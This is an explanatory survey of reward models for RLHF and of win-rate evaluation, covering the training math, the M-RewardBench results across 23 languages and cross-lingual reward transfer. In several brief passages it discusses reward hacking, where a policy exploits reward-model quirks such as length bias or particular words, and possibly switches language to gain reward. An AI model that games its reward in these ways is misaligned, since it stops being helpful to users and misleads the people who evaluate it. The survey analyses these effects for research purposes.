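# Scalar multilingual reward models for RLHF, and how far AlpacaEval-style win rates measure chat quality

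## How a reward model trains a chat model and how a win rate scores it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model then trains to increase the scores, or rewards, that the reward model gives its replies. Researchers commonly report the outcome as a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a human or machine judge prefers the new model's reply to that of a fixed baseline model. Rewards and win rates are both proxies for whether the model has become more helpful to its users, which is harder to observe.

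Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Later work on models that follow written instructions builds on the recipe for InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They made InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3 in three stages. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts (supervised fine-tuning). Contractors then ranked sets of replies to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. In the last stage, which used no human labels, the chat model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

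### From preference pairs to a reward

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two replies, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors four to nine replies at once and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Relative judgements like these are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

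A scalar reward model is a language model with a different last layer. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers at each one. Normally, a final layer converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed this layer and had the network output a single number. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a linear layer that computes this number as a weighted sum of the vector at the token that ends the reply. The network has processed the prompt and the whole reply by that point, so the number can depend on all of it.

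The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The model assumes that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give one way to arrive at it. Suppose a rater perceives each reply's reward plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula follows exactly. Training then picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising, over all pairs, the loss

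$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{chosen}) - r(x, \text{rejected})\big).$$

If the reward model gives the chosen reply 2.1 and the rejected one 0.9, the difference is 1.2, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(1.2) = 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77 = 0.26. If the annotator had picked the other reply, the same rewards would give a probability of 0.23 and a loss of 1.46. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the reward difference is proportional to the probability the model gave to the reply the annotator rejected, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second, so training concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong.

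Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the result of this calculation. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy (the policy is the chat model in training). The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set theirs by shifting the rewards so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

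A reward of 2.1 is not good or bad in itself, and it does not indicate a better response than a reward of 1.5 on a different prompt, because each reward includes an arbitrary quantity that can vary with the prompt. That quantity can also vary with the prompt's language, so an average reward of 3 on English prompts and 1 on Turkish ones is no evidence that the model writes better in English. A rise in average reward on the same prompts, under the same reward model, is meaningful because the arbitrary quantity cancels.

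If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, the size of a difference is also meaningful. It is the log of the odds, so a difference of 1.2 means odds of about 3.3 to 1. The plain loss doesn't use how strongly the annotator felt. Wang and colleagues had annotators mark a reply as slightly better, better or much better, and weighted each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 accordingly. Average accuracy rose from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, a test set that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two replies higher (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*).

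The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says that the conditions for summing up preferences in one number mostly fail. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions. They can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no three numbers can reproduce. A scalar reward model trained on such preferences will still fit some compromise between them.

### Training against the reward

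With the reward model in hand, the aim is a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{expected reward} \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own replies, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain reply, the log ratio is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 that reply pays a cost of 0.23 units of reward.

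Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, add that replies lose coherence without the penalty.

β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back, and its effect is exponential. The policy that exactly solves the problem gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the starting model is equally likely to write either of the two earlier replies, with rewards 2.1 and 0.9, this policy favours the higher-scoring one by 3.3 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 160,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. A smaller β also amplifies mistakes in the reward. Half a unit of undeserved reward multiplies a reply's odds by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1.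 Real training runs move toward the exact solution but stop well short of it.

Ouyang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation) for the optimisation, which can require four models in memory: the policy, the starting model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates, token by token, how much reward is still to come. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the value model is unnecessary because the reward arrives only when the reply is complete, so the whole reply can be treated as a single action. Their preferred method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), samples several replies to the same prompt, scores each one (reward minus KL penalty), and subtracts the mean score of the other replies. Training then makes a reply more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the result.

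With four replies that score 1, 2, 3 and 6:

| Score of the reply | Mean of the other three | RLOO signal | GRPO signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | +4.00 | +1.60 |

The reply that scored 3 matches the average score of the other three, so it has no effect on the policy. Adding 100 to all four scores would again change nothing.

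The last column shows GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, here 3, from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here 1.87. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 would therefore give the same signals as 1, 2, 3 and 6. The KL penalty is part of the loss, not the reward. GRPO drops the value model. Zeng and colleagues write that it also needs no reward model, but their own pseudocode takes one as an input.

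DPO (direct preference optimisation), from Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy without a separate reward model or sampling. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to get the reward that the policy implies, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and puts that reward into the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy then trains directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, as a classifier would.

In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, the simplest REINFORCE-style method had a win rate 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's, depending on the dataset and the starting model.

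### Scoring the result with a win rate

A win rate needs a set of prompts, a judge, and a baseline, the fixed model whose replies serve as the comparison. For each prompt the judge sees the evaluated model's reply and the baseline's, and gives a verdict. The win rate is the average verdict:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or else the judge's probability of preferring the evaluated model's reply. The choice is not trivial. Four probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 average to 60%, while the same four rounded to wins and losses give 75%. AlpacaEval, the best-known benchmark of this type, averages probabilities. At 50% the model is level with the baseline.

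A win rate depends on the baseline as well as the model. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 on 85% of prompts, but on only 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. The win rate also ignores how much better or worse each response is, so a model that is slightly better than the baseline on six prompts out of ten and far worse on the other four scores 60%.

Because of this last property, average reward and win rate can give opposite rankings of two models even when the judge agrees completely with the reward model. Suppose training lowers the reward by 1 on three prompts and raises it by 5 on a fourth. The average reward rises by 0.5. But the trained model's win rate against the model before training is 45% if the judge's probabilities follow the same Bradley-Terry formula, and 25% if the judge only picks a winner for each prompt.

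Ouyang and colleagues used human judges, but human judging is slow and expensive, and language models now do much of it. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, compared the verdicts of two such models, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-L, with those of people on summaries and chat replies in English and Spanish. The models matched the human verdict 59% to 69% of the time, and comparable figures for agreement between people ranged from 63% to 67%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' verdicts reflect quality reasonably well. That seems fair for single verdicts. But averaging over hundreds of prompts cancels only random disagreement, not a consistent bias such as a preference for longer replies, and two judges with equal agreement rates can differ a lot in how biased they are.

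### The chain of substitutions

Between a user's needs and a published win rate, one thing stands in for another four times over:

1. what users find helpful;
2. what annotators choose when they see two replies;
3. what the reward model scores highly;
4. what the trained policy writes;
5. what the judge prefers.

Errors can enter at every step. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who had to guess what other people meant by their prompts and who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They also had the contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Wang and colleagues found only moderate agreement among their annotators (0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and a slight preference for the second reply shown, which won 41.6% of the time against 36.5% for the first. They then dropped the pairs on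 which annotators disagreed most, which raised agreement to 0.878 but meant that the reward model never saw those pairs.

The reward model copies these choices imperfectly. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. Much of the shortfall is disagreement that no model could predict; Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling on older preference test sets at 60% to 70%. But some of the error is systematic. Lambert and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between the length of a reply and its reward. The policy then trains on such regularities, whether or not they relate to helpfulness, and past some point a higher reward no longer brings better replies, which is called reward overoptimisation.

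The judge that computes the win rate will catch the reward model's errors if its own errors are different. If both favour long replies, training lengthens the replies and raises both the reward and the win rate, but users may have gained nothing. Wu and colleagues suspect something similar in their own results. They trained models with a reward model from the same language or from a different one, then graded them with both the same-language reward model and prompted judges. Same-language training came out ahead more often when the reward model graded than when the judges did. They hypothesise that a same-language reward model has quirks, such as scoring particular words higher, which the policy learns and the same reward model then rewards again. This is the extreme case, in which one model both trains and grades. A separate judge should share fewer of the reward model's quirks, but it may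 still share some.

Benchmarks can also link reward models to win rates. Of the 358 pairs in RewardBench's main chat section, 290 come from AlpacaEval, so a developer who picks a reward model by its score on that section is picking it partly for how well it ranks AlpacaEval replies.

Training and evaluating chat models is harder in languages other than English. Most preference data, reward models and benchmark prompts are in English; the InstructGPT data was over 96% English. Text in other languages is easy to find, but preference pairs need human judges, and Wu and colleagues found enough pairs in OpenAssistant, a multilingual collection of rated chats, for only three languages (English, Spanish and Russian). The phrase "multilingual reward model" can therefore mean a model trained on preferences in several languages or one that only scores replies in several languages. An English-trained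 reward model may still rank Turkish replies sensibly, because the language model it is built on learned from text in many languages. But agreement from a judge model that was also trained mostly on English is weak evidence that it does, and the annotators who could settle the question are scarcest in the languages with the least data.

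## M-RewardBench: testing reward models in 23 languages

One way around the shortage of annotators is to reuse existing English labels. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated the preference pairs of RewardBench, the English test set by Lambert and colleagues, and used them to measure how well reward models rank replies in 23 other languages.

Each item is a preference pair, and it counts as correct if the reward model gives the chosen reply the higher reward:

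$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, r(x_i, \text{chosen}_i) > r(x_i, \text{rejected}_i) \,\big].$$

Random guessing scores 50%. The size of the margin doesn't count, so rewards of 2.1 and 0.9 score the same as rewards of 0.91 and 0.9. Accuracies can be compared across languages, unlike raw rewards, because the arbitrary offset in the reward cancels within each pair.

### From English pairs to 23 languages

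RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs. Gureja and colleagues translated them with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and removed pairs with several translation errors or with content that only works in English. For example, they removed a prompt asking for two words that rhyme with "moon" and another asking for grammar corrections to an English sentence. They also removed some programming questions, including ones about Excel functions, because machine translation handled them badly. This left 2,869 pairs per language in four parts. They added a fifth part, on translation, that covers only German and Chinese.

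| Part | Pairs per language | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 296 | General requests, from AlpacaEval and a similar test called MT-Bench |
| Chat-Hard | 407 | Pairs chosen to mislead, many of them adversarial |
| Safety | 736 | Dangerous requests, and harmless ones that sound dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,430 | Solutions to maths problems, and code in six programming languages |
| Translation | 400 | Two translations of one text, to or from English |

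The translation pairs come from MAPLE, a dataset with five translations of each text and scores from human translators. The easy half pairs the best translation with the worst, and the hard half pairs two middle-ranked translations with similar scores.

Gureja and colleagues list 22 languages and apparently reach 23 by counting Chinese twice, once for each script. They class 16 of the 22 as high-resource and six as mid-resource, so the benchmark doesn't test any language with very little data.

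### Accuracy by model type and language

M-RewardBench reports results for 23 models. Four are scalar reward models. Five are chat models trained with DPO, which serve as implicit reward models by scoring a reply highly if DPO made it more likely. The other 14 are generative, which here means general chat models prompted to give a short explanation and a verdict. The prompt includes the name of the language and an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. The scalar models get no such instructions.

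Compared with English, the generative models lost 3 points of accuracy on average and 6 at worst. The scalar and DPO models both lost more than 8 on average and more than 13 at worst. Averaging the published scores within each type gives the following picture for a dozen of the languages:

| Language | Scalar (4 models) | Generative (14 models) | DPO (5 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 76.0 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
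| French | 74.4 | 70.5 | 66.4 |
| Russian | 72.4 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Indonesian | 71.6 | 69.5 | 63.7 |
| Chinese | 71.3 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| Japanese | 69.0 | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Arabic | 67.8 | 67.9 | 59.6 |
| Turkish | 67.5 | 66.9 | 60.6 |
| Persian | 64.1 | 66.7 | 56.9 |
| Hindi | 63.1 | 67.4 | 58.5 |
| Hebrew | 62.8 | 67.2 | 57.8 |
| Greek | 62.3 | 67.6 | 59.6 |

The scalar models were more accurate than the generative ones in Spanish and French and less accurate in Hebrew and Greek. The scalar models' accuracy varied by almost 14 points across languages, compared with less than 4 for the generative models. Average accuracy over all 23 models was highest in Portuguese (70.5) and lowest in Persian (64.1). Gureja and colleagues report Arabic as the lowest, at 62.8, but Arabic averages 66.1 in their own full results.

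The models differ in size and training as well as type, so the averages can't show that type is responsible for the gaps. GPT-4 Turbo leads the list with 83.5, while the weakest generative model, Gemma 1.1 7B, has 58.4. A fairer comparison holds the underlying network fixed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averages 63.8 as a generative model, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model based on the same network, averages 76.2. Preference training added 9 to 16 points in 21 languages but made no difference in Hebrew, where the two models are level (64.0 and 64.1). That is a narrower problem than scalar models being bad at languages in general.

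Most of the drop in accuracy from English to the other languages is in Chat. URM-LLaMa lost 20.8 points in that category and the best DPO model lost 20.4, while none of the seven generative models in the top ten lost more than 3. In Reasoning, the top ten lost only about 2 points on average, perhaps because formulas and code look much the same in any language, so a reward model can rank many of the pairs without understanding much of the surrounding text. Accuracy pooled over all pairs would understate the problem for chat models, because half of the pairs are in Reasoning and only a tenth are in Chat.

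The gap between types of reward model also nearly disappears in the translation part. GPT-4o has the best average at 82.5, and three scalar models score between 79 and 80. All of them score much lower on the hard half. GPT-4o gets 87% to 98% on the easy pairs and 61% to 80% on the hard ones, depending on the translation direction.

Gureja and colleagues find that accuracy tends to rise with the amount of data available in a language. They also report about 67.5% for languages in Latin and Cyrillic script. The effects of data and script are hard to separate, but script seems to matter independently. The scalar models average about 72 in Indonesian and Romanian but 63 to 64 in Hindi and Persian, which are in a higher resource class. Results by language family are less informative because some families are represented by a single language, such as Turkish for Turkic.

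Some of the gap comes from the translations rather than the reward models. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker open translation model, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Translation errors can blur the difference between a good reply and a bad one, which may explain the drop. Perfect translations might therefore raise scores further, but Gureja and colleagues didn't test human translations.

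### The case for and against translated pairs

The main advantage of translation is that every language gets the same items. *MM-Eval* (2024), another multilingual test of reward models and judges, uses different items in different languages, so its scores are hard to compare across languages. On its reasoning questions, the scalar model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scores 72.2% in English, 82.9% in Spanish and 81.4% in Swahili. The model is unlikely to understand Swahili better than English. The English questions are probably harder, but we can't confirm that from the scores alone.

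Because M-RewardBench uses the same items in every language, it can also test whether a model picks the same reply in each one. No model does so consistently, and the most accurate models aren't always the most consistent. Gemma 2 9B, for example, is more accurate than Llama 3 70B but changes its choice between languages more often.

The disadvantage is that a translated English prompt isn't necessarily something a speaker of the other language would ask. Most of the requests in the Chat part came from AlpacaEval and were translated into languages such as Hindi and Turkish, so they cover Turkish bureaucracy, for example, only if an English speaker happened to ask about it. A reward model could score well on M-RewardBench and still be poor at judging replies about local law, food or manners.

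The labels have a similar problem, because the benchmark assumes that the reply people preferred in English is still the better one after translation. Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to label a sample in three languages. Before refinement, the speakers agreed with the existing labels on 80.0% of pairs in Spanish, 84.1% in Hindi and 86.7% in Indonesian, and afterwards on 94% to 98%. This is better evidence that the translations are sound than that preferences stay the same across languages. Most disagreements arose because an annotator preferred a helpful but harmful reply to a refusal in the Safety part. The researchers treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels. That is reasonable for testing a fixed safety policy, but it means the later figures partly measure whether annotators accepted the policy. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge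 that the benchmark doesn't explicitly test for cultural differences in preference.

Translation also preserves flaws in the English pairs. If the chosen replies in some part of RewardBench have more headings and lists than the rejected ones, the translated pairs have the same imbalance in all 23 languages. A reward model that simply gives lists a higher score would then get high accuracy in every language and appear to understand them all. M-RewardBench does not separate formatting from content, whereas RM-Bench, an English benchmark, deliberately varies the style of replies.

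Finally, the English pairs have become too easy. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four scalar reward models on English Chat in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, and three scored 97% to 99%. With scores this near 100%, the test can no longer separate a good English reward model from a very good one, so the measured gap between English and another language may be smaller than the real one.

### One reply, different rewards in different languages

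Zhou and colleagues used the M-RewardBench items to test whether the same reply gets the same score in each language, which accuracy cannot measure. They had four scalar reward models and four prompted judges score each rejected reply on its own, in English and 22 other languages. They describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate.

Languages with less text on the web got higher scores. For the scalar models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average reward was −0.81. English had the lowest average reward. The judges showed a similar but weaker pattern, with differences of 0.4 to 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

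In one example, the question is why free speech leads to hate speech. Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a scalar model, correctly ranked the reply that challenged the premise above the one that accepted it, in both English and Ukrainian. But it gave the worse reply −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A filter with a fixed threshold between those scores would have blocked the English reply and passed the Ukrainian one. With a single threshold, acceptance rates differed across languages by up to 43 percentage points.

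This is a serious problem for filters and a smaller one for RLHF, where any constant offset for the language cancels out. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy might learn to gain reward by switching languages. That is possible, but they translated the prompt along with the reply, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a model answers an English question in Ukrainian.

Reward models may give higher scores when they are less certain. Averages across languages fit this idea, since rewards are higher in languages where the replies' total improbability under the underlying network is higher. But improbability per token hardly varies between languages, while the total varies by a factor of 2.6. Most of the variation in the total must therefore come from the number of tokens, which differs because tokenizers split text in less familiar languages into more pieces. So the effect may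 be partly a bias toward replies with more tokens, rather than more words. This bias probably isn't the whole explanation, because measures of uncertainty that don't use token probabilities also correlate with the scores.

The shift may also depend on the reward model. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a newer scalar model, to score a chat model's replies in seven western European languages. Average rewards differed between languages by at most about 0.9, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 within each language. But the seven languages did not include Greek, Hebrew or Hindi, and the replies were not translations of each other.

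Zhou and colleagues also report accuracy by language and call it stable, but their numbers support this for only some models. The scalar model BTRM-Qwen-2-7B scores between 90% and 98% on Chat in every language. Skywork-Reward-LLaMA falls from 99% in English to 74% in Hebrew, and URM-LLaMa from 97% to 56%. URM-LLaMa's Hebrew score is close to guessing and fits its poor Hebrew result in the earlier test.

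### Newer generative and scalar models

Since 2024 several groups have built generative reward models for many languages. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained one on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The model reads a prompt, one or more replies and a rubric (a written list of criteria), then writes its reasoning, a short explanation and a score. To make the training data, they had GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, judge each example three times: once entirely in English, once with the instructions in the example's own language, and once with the reasoning in that language too. They kept the examples it got right all three times, except those that a smaller model solved consistently.

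| Model | Type | M-RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Generative, no reward training | 86.6 |
| mR3-Qwen3-8B | Generative, 72 languages | 88.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar, English preferences | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Generative, no reward training | 88.5 |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | Generative, 72 languages | 89.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Generative, no reward training | 89.1 |

The training added 3.1 points to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 1.9 to the 8B model and 0.7 to the 14B one. The model did best when both the instructions and its reasoning were in English, even for replies in other languages. Training most improved its reasoning in the language of the reply, and native speakers in 12 languages rated that reasoning well above the untrained model's for logic and factual accuracy.

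Anugraha and colleagues compare mR3 only with other generative models. The table's scalar result, from Zhang and colleagues, suggests that the large 2024 gap between scalar and generative models is mostly gone. The scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and the 8B version of mR3 both start from Qwen3-8B, and their scores differ by 0.2 points. This is a tie, because the scores come from separate runs and the sampling error with 2,869 pairs is about 0.6 points in any one language. Skywork's preference data was English only, so the older scalar models were probably held back more by base models that were weak in other languages than by outputting a single number.

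Skywork-Reward-V2 still does better in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues list 90.2% for German and French, 90.6% for Portuguese, 90.9% for Spanish, 91.0% for Italian and 91.3% for Dutch. Its overall average is 88.2%, so the other 17 languages must average about 87.3%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger general model that they used as a judge, is more even across languages, with 90.8% overall and 90.8% to 91.5% in those six.

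Two other projects cover more languages. *UniRRM* introduces generative models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and a training set in 103 languages. The models first write criteria suited to the type of task and the specific instruction, then judge the replies by them. They can rank a whole list as well as a pair, and their reported performance is close to that of the best models of similar size. In *Verifying the Subjective*, Sha and Zhu (2026) study 50 low-resource languages and argue that scalar rewards generalise poorly across cultures. They break the assessment of a reply into a checklist, have a model justify its verdict on the criteria, and use the result as the reward in GRPO, with an adjustment for length. They report substantial improvements across seven kinds of subjective task, especially where conventional reward models do badly. They used their own test suite, so these improvements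 can't be compared with M-RewardBench scores.

High accuracy on M-RewardBench doesn't show which reward model will train the better chat model. Anugraha and colleagues used DPO to train the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately with two reward models: mR3-Qwen3-14B, and a 49-billion-parameter multilingual generative model from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 project. The two score about the same on M-RewardBench (89.2 and 89.0) but nearly 10 points apart on *MM-Eval* (86.1 and 76.3). The policy trained with mR3 did better on a test of knowledge in 44 languages (68.8% against 66.1%), as the MM-Eval scores would suggest. But the policy trained with the Nvidia model had the higher win rate on open-ended prompts in 23 languages (47.0% against 45.2%, both up from 39.1% before training). For the win rates, GPT-4.1-mini was both judge and baseline, so they also depend on that one model's judgments.

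Generative reward models take more compute to run than scalar models, because they write an assessment for every verdict while a scalar model only outputs a number. Zhang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2 to score 64 replies to each of 20,000 prompts, or 1.28 million replies per language. A generative model that wrote 300 tokens about each reply would have had to produce 384 million tokens per language. If it could only compare replies in pairs, comparing every pair would take 2,016 comparisons per prompt (mR3 avoids this because it can also score single replies). Generative models do give users an explanation they can check and a rubric they can change without retraining. For the high-resource languages in M-RewardBench, the extra compute no longer seems to improve accuracy much. It may be worthwhile in languages like the 50 that Sha and Zhu work on, which M-RewardBench is not designed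 to test.

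## Reward models trained in English and used in other languages

Skywork-Reward-V2's score on M-RewardBench suggests that a reward model trained on English preferences generally works in other languages. If so, developers could collect preference pairs only in English and use the same reward model for every language. Two experiments from 2024 tested this by training reward models in several languages and comparing them on the same task.

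### One reward model for several languages

Wu and colleagues call the language of the reward model's training data the source language and the policy's language the target language. They assume that a good English reply is still good after translation into Spanish, so a reward model that handles both languages should be able to score replies in either.

The experiments covered summarisation and dialogue. The summarisation data came from Seahorse, a dataset of human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Seahorse's raters judged summaries one at a time, so the summarisation reward models were trained to predict "good" or "bad" instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss. The dialogue data were OpenAssistant preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian. The base models, mT5-XL (3.7 billion parameters) for summarisation and the small PaLM-2-XXS for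 dialogue, had both been trained on text in many languages.

Wu and colleagues optimised against each reward model with PPO and with best-of-n, which samples n replies from the unchanged starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward (they used n = 64). PPO did little for dialogue. The baseline for the win rates is the starting model in the target language. Human judges covered English and Spanish:

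| Task and method | Target language | English reward model | Spanish reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-n | English | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| Summaries, best-of-n | Spanish | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| Summaries, PPO | English | 61.4 | 58.7 |
| Summaries, PPO | Spanish | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| Dialogue, best-of-n | English | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Dialogue, best-of-n | Spanish | 52.0 | 56.4 |

Neither reward model showed an advantage in the language it was trained on. For each task and method, the model that did better in English also did better in Spanish. But the differences are small given the sample sizes. The 95% margins are about 10 points for best-of-n, with 100 comparisons per cell, and about 6 points for PPO, with 250.

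Language models judged many more cases. With PaLM-2-L judging best-of-n summaries, a reward model from another language beat the same-language one in 17 of 30 language pairs. The English reward model did so in all five other languages. But the Russian and Vietnamese reward models made German and English summaries slightly worse than the starting model's. With PPO training and GPT-4 as the judge, the Vietnamese reward model was the best source for all five other languages. Wu and colleagues could not predict which pairs would work from the similarity of the languages, the amount of data or the reward model's accuracy. A reward model trained on German and English together did no better than the English one.

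Spanish dialogue with an English reward model is the case most relevant to chat models. The win rate there was 65.0% when judged by PaLM-2-L, 58.0% by GPT-4 and 52.0% by people. The human figure is imprecise, but it is a reason to be cautious about the model judges' more favourable results.

The transfer may partly reflect a preference about length. The English reward model picked the preferred reply in 68.4% of the Spanish dialogue pairs and the Spanish model did so in 67.8%, while a rule based only on length did so in 68.1%. The dialogue reward models agreed with the length rule on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracies alone. A length rule learned from English works just as well on Spanish replies because it doesn't depend on understanding them.

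Reusing a reward model still requires good examples in the target language. When Wu and colleagues trained the starting model on machine-translated English summaries, the best-of-n win rate against the ordinary starting model fell to 14% in German and to 42–47% in the other four languages. Part of that drop came from differences in style between the datasets.

### The same preference pairs in five languages

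Wu and colleagues' reward models learned from different texts and raters in each language, but Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) used the same preference pairs for every language in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They took 86,000 pairs from five English datasets (SafeRLHF, WildGuard, HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and Magpie) and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, rather than people, had labelled more than half of the pool they drew from. They trained one reward model per language on each of two small chat models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and tested them on their own translations of RewardBench, which are separate from M-RewardBench.

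The English reward model had the higher average in all four languages. Hong and colleagues put the advantage at 3 to 4%; their table gives an average of 4.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen. The table below shows by how many points the English reward model beat the target-language one, with Llama's figure first:

| Language | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
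| Spanish | +7.2 / +2.0 | +2.0 / −0.2 | +1.3 / +3.5 | +6.9 / +5.4 | +4.3 / +2.6 |
| Italian | +7.6 / +6.1 | +6.8 / +0.4 | +0.2 / +2.7 | +9.4 / +3.2 | +6.0 / +3.2 |
| Korean | +0.2 / +2.3 | +0.6 / −1.6 | +3.4 / +4.5 | +12.9 / +12.2 | +4.3 / +4.3 |
| Chinese | −14.0 / −11.1 | +4.1 / +3.1 | +1.4 / +2.5 | +26.7 / +16.9 | +4.6 / +2.8 |

Almost three quarters of the total advantage comes from Reasoning. In Chat the gains and losses almost exactly cancel, and in Chinese Chat the English reward models were right on only 54.7% and 58.7% of pairs.

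The advantage also shrinks with a larger model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the English reward model was ahead by only 0.4 points on average and was behind in Spanish. At this size, the target-language reward models were ahead in Chat by about 4 points on average. The claim that English preferences are better therefore holds for 3-billion-parameter models on a test where maths and code count for a quarter of the score, but it may not hold much more widely.

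Hong and colleagues also trained chat models with these reward models. They translated 10,000 prompts, sampled four replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used the replies with the highest and lowest rewards as a preference pair for DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' replies to 805 translated AlpacaEval prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's. Training with the English reward model raised the win rate by up to 9.3 percentage points (in Spanish). It did better than training with the target-language reward model in Spanish, Italian and Korean and tied with it in Chinese.

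The tie is surprising given the English reward models' poor accuracy on Chinese Chat. One possible reason is that a reward model here only has to separate the best of four replies from the worst, which is easier than ranking two similar ones. Another possible reason is that the reward model and the judge both give long replies higher scores. Hong and colleagues report neither reply lengths nor a length correction.

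### Why English might do better

Hong and colleagues explain their result by what training does to the network's internal representations. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages, stacked the five resulting vectors into a matrix, and computed the share of the largest singular value:

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_5}.$$

$f$ is 1 if the five vectors are identical and 0.2 if they have equal length and are at right angles to each other. A higher value means that the network distinguishes less between the languages. Training on English left $f$ close to its value in the original chat model, and training on Korean raised it the most. The changes were larger in Llama, where the target-language reward models also did worse. Hong and colleagues conclude that English training preserves the base model's multilingual knowledge, while training in other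 languages damages it.

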